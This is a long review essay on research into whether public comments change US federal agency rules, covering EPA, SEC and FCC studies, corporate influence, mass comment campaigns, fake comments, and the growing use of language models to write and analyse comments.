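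Agencies' stated responses to comments are a good guide to whether they change a rule's text. When an agency said in its explanation of a final rule that it agreed with a comment, wording from the comment entered the rule 74% of the time, compared with 53% when it agreed in part and under 3% when it disagreed.

Alexander Love's study of 854 rules, *Hearing, not heeding* (2026), is less encouraging, since roughly two thirds of the citations came with no change to the text. According to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Love's explanation is that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record that will stand up in court, while keeping control of the policy. That fits Shapiro's finding that agencies were least likely to accept the arguments they answered at greatest length.

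The two-thirds figure may overstate how often agencies dismiss commenters. Some of the comments that an agency cites will have supported the draft, so those commenters got what they wanted without any change to the text. Agencies also receive contradictory requests and have to refuse some of them. The rules Shapiro studied changed on about 38% of issues, and the agencies in DOCKET agreed at least in part with 36% of the comments they answered. So when an agency publicly responds to a point, commenters seem to get something in roughly a third of cases or a little more. That is far more often than "Kabuki theater" suggests, but it applies only to points that the agency chose to discuss.

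### Would the rules have changed anyway?

Fan and Yao looked for the influence of comments on EPA rules by comparing the parts of each rule that people commented on with the parts they ignored, and their results are sobering.

One study covered 36 rulemakings, some chosen at random within bands for year and number of comments, and others chosen because they had attracted unusual attention. It used a language model to compare the obligations in these rules with about 70,000 comments. The model matched comments to only 684 of the obligations, or 5.6%, and only 168 obligations had drawn five or more commenters.

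The EPA revised 69.0% of those 168 obligations and 51.5% of the rest. But the evidence for a link within a single rulemaking is inconclusive, so much of the gap may come from differences between rules.

The EPA revised about 6,300 obligations, but commenters addressed only 684, so at least about 89% of the revisions were to obligations that drew no comment. Fan and Yao suggest other causes, including White House review, second thoughts among the agency's technical staff, statutory deadlines and the threat of lawsuits.

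This is strong evidence against the idea that comments drive most changes in EPA rules, but weaker evidence that they do little. A comment on one obligation can lead to changes in many others. For example, if a trade association persuades the EPA to give factories another year to comply, the agency may have to alter dozens of dates that the association never mentioned. Broad complaints about cost may have the same effect, and a method that links comments to individual obligations would miss their influence. The software also checked only comments whose wording was fairly close to an obligation, and Fan and Yao did not measure how many relevant comments it missed.

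They also asked whether the direction of the comments mattered. If agencies followed the balance of opinion, they should be more likely to revise obligations that commenters opposed than ones that commenters supported. The EPA revised 62.3% of obligations with at least one opponent and 68.3% of those with at least one supporter, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Some obligations had both, so the groups overlap. The test also doesn't measure whether a revision gave commenters what they wanted. If a commenter opposed a limit, loosening it and tightening it would both count as revisions. Earlier work by Amy McKay and Susan Yackee (2007), which Shapiro summarises, did look at direction. They found that when comments conflicted, agencies were often more likely to move towards the side that had sent more substantive comments.

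Fan and Yao found more changes of substance by reading the EPA's revisions themselves than the software had found. The EPA had revised 116 of the obligations that drew five or more commenters, and the software classed half of these as merely edited. Fan and Yao read all 116, asking whether a regulated company would have to behave differently, and decided that 100 were changes of substance. The EPA therefore changed the substance of about 60% of all the obligations that drew that many commenters. Nobody has read a large sample of obligations that drew no comments with the same care, so it is impossible to say whether 60% is high.

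Politics may also affect how agencies respond, but the evidence is thin and mixed. In exploratory tests, Fan and Yao found the link between comments and revisions mainly in rules proposed between 2010 and 2015, and found it weakest in rules finished under the Trump administration. Shapiro found that agencies agreed with 61% of commenters' points on three rules finished under George W. Bush and 34% on nine finished under Barack Obama. Commenters on the Obama rules asked for stricter regulation more often, which may explain the difference, and three Bush rules are too few to settle the question.

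All of these studies also leave out proposals that agencies withdrew partly because of comments. As Shapiro points out, an agency that accepts that its whole proposal is unlawful will withdraw it, leaving no final rule to compare with the draft. These proposals are therefore missing from his 708 issues and from the survival rates. They may be few, but they would be among the clearest cases of influence.

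## Whose comments get results?

When agencies respond to a point, commenters get something in roughly a third of cases, but that average covers commenters as different as banks, pensioners with a few shares, law professors and environmental charities. Most researchers who have compared such groups find that companies do better than ordinary members of the public, but they disagree about why. Companies may do better because they tell an agency things it did not know, which is what a comment period is for, or because they have money, contacts and lawyers. Political scientists use the term "regulatory capture" when an agency ends up serving the businesses it is supposed to regulate.

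### Business and everyone else

Susan Yackee and Jason Yackee (2006) analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, looking for a "bias toward business". They found that business commenters had an important influence on the content of final rules and that other commenters did not. Business influence increased with the share of commenters that were businesses. They concluded that comment periods had done less to democratise rulemaking than some scholars had suggested.

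This was a surprise because earlier studies had found little sign that businesses had disproportionate influence. But the sample is small and old, and the result is a correlation between what businesses asked for and what agencies did. Over-proposal would produce the same pattern if businesses usually ask for softer rules. The finding about the share of business commenters has a similar weakness. Businesses may dominate a docket because nobody else cares about the rule, and an agency can easily give way when nobody argues the other side.

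### Small investors at the SEC

The SEC is a good place to look for a business bias because it regulates companies largely on behalf of investors, and both groups send it comment letters. *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), by Chuck Downing, Gabriel Pündrich and Gabriel Voelcker, describes the largest study of these letters. The study covered more than 65,000 letters on 417 rules that the SEC proposed between 1995 and 2024.

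When the SEC proposes a rule, it lists specific questions for the public. Downing and his co-authors used a language model to extract every question and match it to the answers in each comment letter, which gave them about 395,000 positions. They sorted the writers into firms, sophisticated investors such as hedge funds, experts (academics, auditors and lawyers) and retail investors (ordinary people who own shares). They then checked whether each position agreed with the draft, and whether it agreed with the SEC's final decision to adopt or drop the provision.

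Firms agreed with the draft 64% of the time and small investors 39% of the time. The letters can't have caused that gap, because the SEC wrote the draft before they arrived. Some of the gap may come from lobbying before the draft, and some from who chooses to write. Small investors who are content with a proposal have little reason to send a letter, so the 39% doesn't reliably show what small investors in general think.

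The table compares the groups' answers to the same question. It shows, in percentage points, how much more or less likely each group was than the average letter writer to be on the matching side.

| | Agreed with the draft | Matched the outcome when the SEC adopted the provision | Matched the outcome when the SEC dropped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | +7.9 | +1.2 | −8.8 |
| Small investors | −7.1 | slightly below average | about +7 |

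The firms' edge almost disappears among adopted provisions, and small investors do well only among the dropped ones. Downing and colleagues conclude that small investors are better able to block provisions than to shape them. They argue that the SEC takes a legal risk when it rewrites a provision and may have to go through more procedure, so abandoning the provision is often easier than fixing it if commenters push back hard.

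The veto is plausible, but the table is weak evidence for it. If the SEC had chosen at random which provisions to drop, small investors would have been on the winning side of about 61% of the dropped provisions, because they disagreed with the drafts 61% of the time. Firms would have been on the winning side of only about 36%. Small investors would seem to have a veto even if nobody had read their letters. The adjusted figures look much like this, since the small investors' 7-point advantage on dropped provisions is almost exactly as large as their 7-point disadvantage on drafts. But random choice would not explain why the firms' edge on adopted provisions is as small as 1.2 points. The SEC may have been more willing to adopt provisions on which firms and other writers agreed.

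A further test also counts against the small investors' veto. Each group's support for a provision, considered alone, predicted that the SEC would adopt it. When the researchers considered all four groups together, support from firms, sophisticated investors and experts still predicted adoption, but support from small investors was no longer a statistically significant predictor. Downing and his co-authors see this as further evidence that small investors can kill rules but not create them. However, if small investors had a real veto, their opposition should make a provision less likely to survive whatever the other groups thought, so their support would still help to predict adoption. The result fits at least as well with small investors having little effect either way.

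Cases where groups openly disagreed are more informative. When at least 80% of the firms took one side and at least 80% of the small investors took the other, the outcome was about 4.4 points less likely to match the small investors' view. When small investors clashed with experts, the outcome matched both groups' views less often and the firms' views more often. Firms that wrote through an association also did slightly better, by about 2.5 points on adopted provisions.

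These differences are modest, and Downing and his co-authors don't claim that the letters caused the outcomes or that the SEC is captured. The SEC could side with firms for good reasons, since it must encourage companies to raise money as well as protect investors.

### Managers and their shareholders

To tell whether the changes companies win are good for the people a rule is meant to protect, a researcher needs some independent sign. Du and colleagues, who linked comment letters to particular changes in 25 SEC rules, use share prices. Their rules concern corporate governance, such as executive pay, disclosure and shareholder voting. Managers and shareholders may have conflicting interests on these subjects, because managers often prefer less scrutiny and shareholders may want more.

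About 96% of companies' letters sided with managers, asking for less oversight, lower compliance costs or more discretion for managers, compared with 29% of academics' letters, 23% of institutional investors' and 8% of individuals'. Only about one in 300 companies wrote about any given rule, and those that did tended to have features that finance researchers associate with weak governance. Companies were considerably more likely to write if their chief executive also chaired the board, if they had a lot of cash, or if they had few large investors among their owners.

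Du and his co-authors identified 49 substantive changes between the drafts and the final rules, of which 28 favoured managers, 13 favoured shareholders and 8 were neutral. One concerned the plans that executives set up in advance so they can trade their company's shares without being accused of insider trading. The SEC's draft would have made directors and officers wait 120 days after adopting a plan before trading under it. Chevron, FedEx and the US Chamber of Commerce were among those who thought that was too long, while the Council of Institutional Investors and the trade union federation AFL-CIO wanted a long wait. The final rule cut the period to 90 days in many cases.

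Each letter gained a point when the SEC cited it in discussing a change that went its way, and lost a point when the change went against it. Company letters averaged 0.24, academics' letters −0.10, and all letters 0.04. The gap between companies and academics was still about 0.35 after the researchers adjusted for the length and quality of the letters. It was wider on rules that would constrain managers more. Company letters also scored higher when they closely resembled letters from trade associations and law firms.

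Part of this gap comes from the side companies take. Most changes that favoured either side favoured managers, so anyone asking for a softer rule had a better chance of a match, and the comparison does not adjust for a letter's position. But position cannot explain everything, because about 74% of trade associations' letters also favoured managers, yet they did not score significantly higher than academics' letters.

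The 0.7% fall in the shares of companies that had won changes favouring managers, about $72 million for a company worth $10 billion, is also relevant to the argument about capture. If those companies had only been telling the SEC about costs that would have hurt their shareholders, their share prices should have risen or at least held steady. Du and his co-authors conclude that managers used the comment process to protect themselves at their shareholders' expense.

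The same companies' shares rose by about 0.7% when the SEC published its tough draft, which suggests that investors welcomed the prospect of stricter oversight at those companies, although the evidence for this rise is statistically weak. If investors had instead been disappointed because they hoped for an even softer rule, the shares should have fallen when the draft came out.

The price falls show that investors marked down the companies whose managers had lobbied successfully. They do not show that the softer rules themselves lowered share prices by 0.7%, because the figures measure each company against the rest of the market, and most of the market was subject to the same rule. Du and his co-authors interpret the falls in much the same way, as a sign that investors had learned how entrenched those managers were. The falls are still better evidence of capture than a match between a rule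 and a company's request, because they suggest that the companies' own shareholders disagreed with the managers.

### Finding allies

Agencies often treat agreement among different kinds of people as a sign that a request is reasonable. Maraam Dwidar, a political scientist at Georgetown University, found that agencies respond to interest groups' comments especially when the comments come from coalitions of different types of organisation, according to the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*. Agencies preferred these mixed coalitions' recommendations to those of business-dominated coalitions. Smaller groups could therefore gain influence by joining with others. Mixed coalitions may also do well partly because they form most easily around sensible requests that an agency would have granted anyway.

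If agencies trust a mixed group more than a group of companies, a company has a reason to find allies outside business. Bertrand and colleagues examined whether companies pay for such allies. They matched grants that the charitable foundations of 1,397 large US companies made to nonprofits with comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2016.

A nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if the company had given it a grant the previous year. The researchers compared the same company and the same nonprofit at different times, so the result does not simply reflect a lasting shared interest in, say, health policy. On the most economically important rules, for every five comments from companies, agencies received three from nonprofits with financial ties to a company that commented on the same rule. About half of those ties involved a grant in the same year or the year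 before.

After a company gave a nonprofit a grant, the nonprofit's comment was closer in wording to the company's than other comments on the rule were, and closer than the pair's comments usually were. When a recent grant recipient had commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule also resembled the company's comment more closely, and the agency was more likely to cite the company. This shows that the agency paid attention to the company's comment, but not necessarily that it agreed.

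Bertrand and her co-authors give two explanations. One is that some nonprofits change their comments in return for money. The other, more innocent, is that companies give to nonprofits that already agree with them, and the money pays for comments the nonprofits couldn't otherwise afford to write. For this second explanation to hold, companies would have to choose which nonprofits to fund very precisely, because the wording of the comments grows closer after a grant even within a narrow set of issues. The researchers accept that it could still be true.

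Even then, an agency that doesn't know about the grant will probably treat the nonprofit as independent. Some companies seem to understand this. In a leaked 2010 email about outsiders who would defend its weedkiller Roundup, a Monsanto executive wrote that the key would be "keeping Monsanto in the background" to protect the information's credibility. The study can only trace grants from company foundations, but companies can also give directly, so the true number of connected comments is probably higher. Many grants, however, have nothing to do with lobbying. The nonprofit that commented most often in the sample was the Center for Biological Diversity, a conservation group that few companies would choose to speak for them.

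Groups with money can also gain allies by hiring former officials, who know the agency's staff and how its rules get written. In *The Limits of the Revolving Door*, Dwidar and Thomas expected groups that employed former officials to get better results. They studied 1,849 comments that 50 interest groups sent to 86 agencies between 2000 and 2016, and used plagiarism software to count the words in each comment that reappeared in matching phrases in the final rule. Of these groups' 749 lobbyists, 56% had previously worked for the federal government.

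Dwidar and Thomas found no link between employing former officials and getting words into rules. Even groups whose lobbyists had worked at federal agencies did no better, although only 49 of the 749 lobbyists had. They also found no significant link between a group's income and its success. The software cannot detect a comment that persuaded an agency to leave something out, so the test misses some successes. Dwidar and Thomas also suggest that former officials may be most useful before the agency publishes a draft. The result still counts against the simplest version of the capture argument, in which an agency gives way during the comment period because it knows the person asking.

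### Do companies win on information?

Companies can fairly answer much of this by saying that they send agencies what agencies need. Dwidar and Thomas found that longer comments did better, and suggested that length reflects detail. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* cites a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, who valued data and technical recommendations. Supplying these can be expensive. According to *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)*, some organised interests spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on a professional comment.

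Ordinary people seldom send anything comparable. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) reports that individuals mostly sent mass comments with little new information on five energy and environmental proposals. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* describes a study of 90 EPA rulemakings on toxic substances, in which regulated firms sent the vast majority of the detailed comments. In the SEC letters that Du and his co-authors studied, individuals wrote 368 words on average and companies 2,186. A language model rated the letters' sophistication out of ten, giving individuals 3.4 and companies 7.1. Length and sophistication both predicted a letter's success when the researchers did not account for who had sent it.

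This probably explains much of the gap between companies and individuals, but it explains much less of the gap between companies and experts. Academics wrote the longest letters to the SEC, at about 5,100 words, and were among the least successful writers. Once Du and his co-authors accounted for who sent a letter, its sophistication no longer predicted success. *SEC Rulemaking* (Pritchard, Guseva and colleagues, 2025) found that academics' comments had no statistically significant effect at any stage. Downing and his co-authors found that the SEC cites experts far more often than the experts' success would predict. They suggest that the SEC uses experts' letters to frame its reasons even when it does not do what the experts asked.

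Evidence from AI policy also gives reason to doubt that companies are the best-informed commenters. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Sarah Tran and her co-authors at the University of Washington counted the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. At equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as comments from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses mostly cited websites. When they cited their own research, 64% of the papers were preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38% for universities.

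Tran and her co-authors conclude that these comments do not fit the view that companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence. But trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited more legal and government sources than businesses did, so companies may leave that work to them. The study measured what commenters supplied, not whether agencies used it.

A count of sources may also miss the information that matters most. A manufacturer knows what a new filter would cost and how long its factory would have to close to install it. It can report this without citing anyone, and no professor could supply the figures. The language model's scores for the SEC letters could reflect how detailed and clear an argument was, but not whether the SEC already knew the facts in it. The EPA focuses most on data it did not have when it wrote the draft, so a company's letter could be more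 useful to an agency than an equally sophisticated one from an academic. None of these studies measures such information directly, so this explanation remains the best defence of the companies' advantage.

The defence works less well for a finding about an EPA rule on emission standards. Costa, Desmarais and Hird (2019), in *Public Comments' Influence on Science Use in U.S. Rulemaking*, compared comments with the research the EPA cited in its analysis of the rule's costs and benefits, to see whose comments had changed which research it cited. Industry groups and members of Congress had the strongest effect. An industry group may well know of studies that the EPA has missed, but members of Congress are an unlikely source of better science. They have power over the agency's budget and the laws it works under. The finding is suggestive at most, because the study covered a single rule and relied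 on similar wording to detect influence.

Companies can also threaten to sue. The SEC keeps memoranda of its meetings with people who lobby it in person. Pritchard and his co-authors found that the SEC was less likely to adopt proposals with more of these memoranda, and that the rules it did adopt were more likely to be challenged in court. They conclude that people who go to the expense of lobbying in person are credible when they threaten to sue. The SEC has reason to take such threats seriously. In 2011, after a business group sued, a federal court struck down its rule on shareholders' nominations to company boards. Du and his co-authors also think that the SEC may give more weight to commenters who can afford a lawsuit.

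Shapiro, however, found that agencies seldom accept legal objections. This may be because the threat of a lawsuit helps a company more than the legal arguments in its letter do. An agency can reject those arguments and still give way on the deadline or threshold the company cares about most. If so, a cost estimate from a company that can sue gives the agency a respectable reason for a concession it also wants to make to avoid a lawsuit, and the agency's published explanation will mention only the estimate.

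## Do mass campaigns work, and what do machine-written comments change?

Groups that cannot afford a lawsuit or a cost study can still ask their supporters to write. An organisation drafts a short letter and emails it to its members, who add their names and sometimes a line of their own, and thousands of nearly identical comments reach the docket. Environmental groups and others who want stricter rules run most of these mass comment campaigns in the United States, though businesses run them too. The letters alone seem to do little to change a rule. It is harder to tell whether they help the groups' lawyers, partly because groups often campaign when they expect to lose.

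### Form letters at the EPA

Balla, Beck and colleagues, in *Lost in the Flood?*, studied 22 rules that the EPA proposed from 2012 onwards and finished before Barack Obama left office in January 2017. The rules drew 1,049 campaigns, 363 of them on the Clean Power Plan, which limited carbon dioxide from power stations. Half of the campaigns brought in 285 letters or fewer, but a few enormous ones raised the average to about 8,000. The letters averaged 227 words and usually gave an opinion for or against the rule, with little evidence.

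The researchers compared the campaigns with a random sample of 417 comments from companies and other organisations, up to 20 per rule. They counted how often the EPA referred to each campaign or comment in its written replies. They could do this only where the EPA identified comments by number, so the count covers 409 campaigns and 311 organisations' comments. The EPA mentioned about 80% of each kind at least once, but it mentioned organisations' comments 14 times on average and campaigns 3 times. It referred to one power company's comment on wastewater 154 times.

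Longer comments raise more points for the agency to mention, but the gap remained when Balla and colleagues accounted for length, who sent the comment and the type of rule. They estimated that the EPA would mention an otherwise typical organisation's comment 11 times and a similar campaign 3 times.

A mention is only a procedural response, so the researchers also compared each draft with the final rule on five dimensions: how many companies or sites it covered, how many activities or substances it covered, how strict the limits were, when the deadlines fell, and how much monitoring it required. For each comment, they calculated the share of relevant dimensions on which the rule had moved the way the commenter wanted.

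| | Organisations' comments | All campaigns | Campaigns by regulated industries | Campaigns by groups wanting strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average mentions by the EPA | 14 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Average proportion of dimensions matched | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.16 |

The organisations did better than the campaigns, but they asked for different things. Regulated businesses sent 81% of the organisations' comments, and most of those asked for leniency. Environmental groups, unions and their allies ran 68% of the campaigns, and most of those wanted the EPA to go further. When the researchers allowed for the sponsor's side and the comment's length, the gap in matches was no longer statistically significant. This test covered only 893 comments instead of 1,313, because the researchers could not always identify a sponsor. But the estimated gap also shrank by more than half, so the smaller sample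 probably isn't the whole explanation.

Industry's form letters matched the final rule almost as often as the average organisation's comment did, which suggests that the request mattered more than the format. Balla and his co-authors had expected environmental campaigns to do well under Obama, whose officials broadly shared their aims. The campaigns may have done poorly because a sympathetic EPA had already gone as far as it thought it could in the draft. If so, companies asking for relief could still win some, but requests to go further would fail, and an environmental group could score zero on this measure while being quite happy with the rule.

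The number of letters had no detectable effect. Its correlation with both the number of mentions and the proportion of matches was 0.01.

### Lawyers and letters together

In *Policy Influence*, Judge-Lord objects that studies like this one make the wrong comparison. He scores whole coalitions rather than single letters, so he argues that researchers should compare how successful a group's lawyers are with and without a campaign behind them. He also objects to treating each organisation's letters as a separate campaign. That gives nearly 50 campaigns per rule, although an EPA rule seldom has more than two or three sides running campaigns. If 40 allied groups ask for the same thing and lose, they count as 40 failures.

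The 2015 Waters of the United States rule, which defined the streams and wetlands that federal pollution law protects, is an example of how a long, detailed comment and a mass campaign can fit together. The Natural Resources Defense Council sent a 69-page comment on behalf of several groups, and 15 allied organisations gathered about 944,000 comments in support. The EPA kept the protections the groups wanted for tributaries and nearby waters, and added some for seasonal pools and prairie wetlands. It did not change the exemptions for ditches and waste treatment systems.

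Judge-Lord scored this as a partial success, 1 on a scale from −2 (the rule moved the opposite way) to 2 (the coalition got most of what it wanted). He gave the same score to three environmental groups, led by Earthjustice, that ran no campaign. They wanted the EPA to end a lenient policy on fine-particle pollution, and it did, but it let states delay.

To see whether campaigns help in general, he and his assistants coded 6,171 documents by hand. He chose 31 rules at random from those that had drawn a campaign, and added 45 on which the same organisations had commented without a campaign. He grouped the commenters into 256 coalitions, 102 of which contained only one organisation. Forty-six coalitions ran a campaign, which he defined as more than 99 copies of a form letter.

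He found little evidence that campaigns directly help. Business-led and other private-interest coalitions scored about 0.45 points higher with a campaign than without one, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no difference. Public-interest coalitions scored about a point lower with a campaign. Support for the agency's draft mattered much more, since coalitions that supported it scored about 1.5 points higher than those that opposed it.

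A million letters probably don't make an agency less willing to help. Judge-Lord thinks public-interest groups often campaign even when they expect to lose, because a campaign brings in members and donors for later fights. Businesses have less need to recruit, so they tend to campaign only when they think they can win. When he followed the same organisations across several rules, the poor results of public-interest campaigns came mostly from losses under Donald Trump.

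These results are good evidence that campaigns don't usually transform a coalition's chances, but weaker evidence that they do nothing. A coalition whose campaign turns a heavy defeat into a milder one will still look less successful than one that won an easy fight without any letters.

### Through Congress

Letters may also work indirectly, by reaching members of Congress, who can overturn agencies' rules. This seems to have happened with the national Do Not Call list. Officials at the Federal Trade Commission wanted to curb telemarketing calls but expected the industry's allies in Congress to stop them. When the agency published its draft, consumer groups encouraged people to write in support, and thousands did. Officials later said that the response had "scared off" the members of Congress the industry was relying on. The following year, Congress wrote the agency's authority for the rules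 into law.

This case is persuasive, but people remember it because it worked. Across many rules, Judge-Lord found that more form letters came with more letters from members of Congress, but contentious rules attract both, so this doesn't show that one causes the other. He also writes that coalitions do better when they bring in more members of Congress, but his regression does not support this. Each additional member was associated with a gain of 0.008 points on his scale, about a third of the estimate's standard error. The members who wrote also tended to side with business-led coalitions, although public-interest groups run most of the campaigns.

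Benjamin Kinnard (2026), in *Why Comment?*, tested whether an agency pays more attention to the members of Congress who could do it the most harm. He studied 255 comments that members sent the SEC on 63 rules it proposed from 2010 onwards and later finalized. The SEC cited 149 of them when explaining the final rules. It was no more likely to cite comments signed by the chair of a committee overseeing it, by members of the majority party, or by members of the president's party. The number of signatures made no significant difference either.

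The SEC was about 12 percentage points more likely to cite a comment if it had twice as many pages. Kinnard concludes that the SEC responds to information and not to power, which fits the EPA evidence well. But a longer comment also contains more points to cite, whatever their quality.

The finding about power is weaker than it sounds. Few committee chairs sign comments, so the margin of error on their advantage is about plus or minus 30 percentage points. Citations are also a poor measure of influence. A committee chair who wants something from the SEC has better tools than a comment, including hearings, and this study would not capture their effects. Kinnard notes that other research has found agencies giving priority to requests from majority-party members, and that the SEC's relative independence may make it unusual.

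### Not a vote

The US Administrative Procedure Act does not require agencies to consider how many comments arrive, and focuses on the substance of the different arguments, according to Marcum and Paine's *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026). They both used to handle public comments in federal jobs, and think a high total can mask the few comments that would help an agency improve its rule. Agencies often make a similar point about volume. When several campaigns wrote to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, it replied that their numbers might show public interest in a topic, but that it had to decide on the facts and the law.

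Sometimes the number of people on each side is clearly irrelevant to a decision. The Fish and Wildlife Service received about 670,000 comments when it considered whether to list the polar bear as a threatened species. But the law required it to use the best scientific and commercial data available, and the number of people who love polar bears is not evidence of how many bears there are.

Nina Mendelson (2011), in *Rulemaking, Democracy, and Torrents of E-Mail*, accepts that comments are not votes but argues that agencies ignore too many of them. She points out that Congress often leaves value judgments to agencies, whose staff have no special expertise in making them. For example, a scientist can estimate how many cancers a limit on arsenic in drinking water would prevent, but cannot determine from the data how much risk people should have to accept. Many comments from ordinary people are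 about these judgments, yet Mendelson finds that agencies tend to answer the technical comments and pass over the rest.

In one of her examples, the Consumer Product Safety Commission was setting standards for infant bath seats to reduce drownings. Some commenters asked for a ban, arguing that the extra choice for consumers was not worth the danger of a parent leaving a baby alone. The commission did not reply to them. In 2003, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than a million comments on a plan to let companies own more broadcasters in the same market. About 99.9% of them opposed the plan, but the FCC went ahead.

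Mendelson suggests that a large number of comments on a question of values should at least prompt an agency to investigate further, though she does not want agencies to follow the majority. If agencies won't investigate, she thinks they should admit that public comment has only a limited role.

This demand is reasonable, and it avoids the most obvious objection to counting comments, that commenters choose themselves. A docket with 900,000 letters from environmental groups shows that those groups organise well, and perhaps that their supporters care strongly, but not what the other 300 million people think. An agency could treat the letters as a reason to find out, for instance by paying for a survey, without having to trust the total. But it would still have to decide which totals deserve a response, and that has become harder.

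### What a total is worth

The FCC's two proceedings on net neutrality are the best-known cases. In 2014 it proposed to let internet providers sell faster delivery to companies willing to pay. About a million comments had arrived by July, many of them from campaigns against these "fast lanes", and the FCC changed course. The political scientists Rachel Potter and Mark Richardson, whom Balla and colleagues cite, concluded that it had "capitulated to the demands" of the campaigns. The result matched what the campaigns wanted, but this was a prominent political fight, and it is difficult to separate the effect of the comments from that of other pressure on the FCC.

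The 2017 proceeding on repealing the net neutrality rules drew millions of fake comments, and the FCC went ahead with the repeal. Its explanation cited particular comments by number, which agencies rarely do. Spangher and colleagues, who built the DOCKET dataset, report that another researcher used these numbers to recover about 1,200 links between comments and replies. Their own software found about nine times that number of additional links, because the FCC often answered a group of commenters without naming any of them. Even so, the FCC was replying to a few thousand arguments, and the millions of other comments added almost nothing to its explanation.

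The fakes therefore mattered less to the legal argument than they might seem to, because an agency can answer the arguments in a fake comment as it would any others. They did much more damage to the use Mendelson has in mind, because an official can't judge what the public thinks from the total when millions of the comments in a docket are fraudulent. The fraud also gives anyone who dislikes the real comments an excuse to ignore them.

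The total can be wrong even without fake comments. Until September 2026, the form on the federal government's comment website asked people who attached a file how many people or organisations the file represented. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, explain that users could enter any number up to 999,999 and the site added it to the published total. When they tried this on a Bureau of Land Management docket, the count went from 310 to over a million by the next day.

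Reporters had been saying that a proposal to change how the government administers grants had received 500,000 comments. It had actually received just over 164,000, which is still unusually high, since dockets rarely reach 100,000. The agency that runs the site removed the question on 4 September. Six days later it relabelled the count and rewrote its description.

State and local officials have the same problem. In August 2026 the Society of Environmental Journalists (SEJ), in *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy*, reported that officials in some US communities were receiving floods of seemingly fake comments against renewable energy and in favour of fossil fuels. People can send fake comments without a language model, and the net neutrality docket filled up with them years before chatbots could write letters.

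### When software writes the comment

Language models can make fake or mass-produced comments harder to detect, because researchers and agencies that filter out duplicates usually recognise a campaign by its repeated wording. Judge-Lord treated comments as form letters if they shared a ten-word phrase with at least 99 others, and the software behind DOCKET merged near-identical letters in a similar way. A model can write 50,000 letters for one organiser without repeating a phrase, and this kind of software would probably count them as 50,000 separate opinions.

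Many people will use the same tools honestly, to express their own views. To see what the models contribute on their own, Spangher and colleagues gave five of them proposed rules from 558 dockets and asked how the rules should change. The most capable was OpenAI's GPT-5, and newer models may do better. The researchers split the answers into claims and used another model to check whether any real commenter had made the same point about the same rule.

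Between 18% and 30% of the models' claims matched a claim that a person had made. Giving a model real comments as examples, or letting it search a database of evidence, did not change that share much. The models were much better at imitating how people write. Depending on the model, between 65% and 80% of the stylistic features in their comments, such as citing market trends, also appeared in real comments on the same rule.

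More than half of the models' claims were about the same topic as a real comment but made a different point, and some of those points may have been useful. The kinds of claims the models made are more worrying than their novelty. The table compares model-written claims, mostly from GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, with those of real commenters.

| Share of claims that | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
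| Ask the agency to modify the proposal | 85.9% | 43.8% |
| Oppose the proposal outright | 5.1% | 30.4% |
| Make a procedural argument | 60.3% | 15.7% |
| Argue from values | 4.5% | 26.6% |
| Argue from personal experience | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Someone who asks a chatbot to "write a comment on this rule" may therefore send something milder and more bureaucratic than they would have written. Much of what the chatbot leaves out is what Mendelson wants agencies to hear. When a model and a person addressed the same point, most models' positions also matched those of labour unions least often, in one case only 26% of the time. About three quarters of the unions' claims concerned safety, compared with 6% of the models'. Telling a model to write as a union advocate changed its position more than its arguments.

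The test shows what models write when nobody tells them what to argue. A campaign organiser would supply the position, and probably the evidence, so the 18–30% figure is a poor guide to how convincing an organised campaign could be. A well-informed person might also do better with the same tool. Agencies respond to length and detail, and a model can help a hobbyist drone flyer produce both, although the flyer would still have to tell it that the local field has no phone signal.

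Fluent comments could also waste an agency's time. Staff can set aside 10,000 copies of "protect our rivers" quickly, but they may have to check a detailed technical claim before they can reject it. If anyone can produce such claims for almost nothing, staff may take longer to reach the best-informed commenters, or give them less attention.

### When software reads the comment

Agencies are also beginning to use AI, and at least seven federal agencies report using it to help analyse comments, according to Spangher and colleagues. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that agencies go further and use AI to group comments by issue, flag near-duplicates that one sender has generated, and record how the agency dealt with each objection. That could make the sorting more consistent and easier for outsiders to check.

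Grouping comments by issue would solve much of the legal problem that machine-written campaigns create. If 50,000 differently worded letters make one objection, the agency needs to answer it only once. But grouping doesn't help an official who wants to know how many people hold that view.

SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports a warning from former federal officials that courts may overturn actions that agencies take with the help of AI. An agency whose software overlooked an important objection might find it harder to show, as the FAA did in its drone case, that it had considered the comments.

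It also matters whether the software treats commenters alike. The obvious test is to submit the same comment under different names, such as those of a company, a charity and a private citizen, and see whether the software summarises or ranks it differently. Fan and Yao, who used GPT-5 to link comments to EPA requirements, acknowledge that they did not run such a test and that the model may carry biases from its training data.

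The closest evidence is *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025), which tested how language models summarise European Parliament debates. When the models summarised a whole debate at once, all of them under-represented people who spoke in the middle. Summarising in stages reduced that problem but revealed differences in how well the summaries represented the political parties. Although a list of comments is not a debate, an agency that asks a model to summarise hundreds of them at once could easily run into the first problem, and a comment's influence on the summary might then depend on its position in the file.

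Some comments may not reach the model. Spangher and colleagues could extract usable text from only about 71% of comments, partly because their software could not read some of the PDF files. Agencies hold the original files and may do better. The accuracy of one of their matching tools also varied a lot between agencies. It worked well at the FAA and very poorly at the Food and Drug Administration, although they had few examples to test it on there. A stronger model then checked the likely matches, but it could not restore any that the first tool had discarded.

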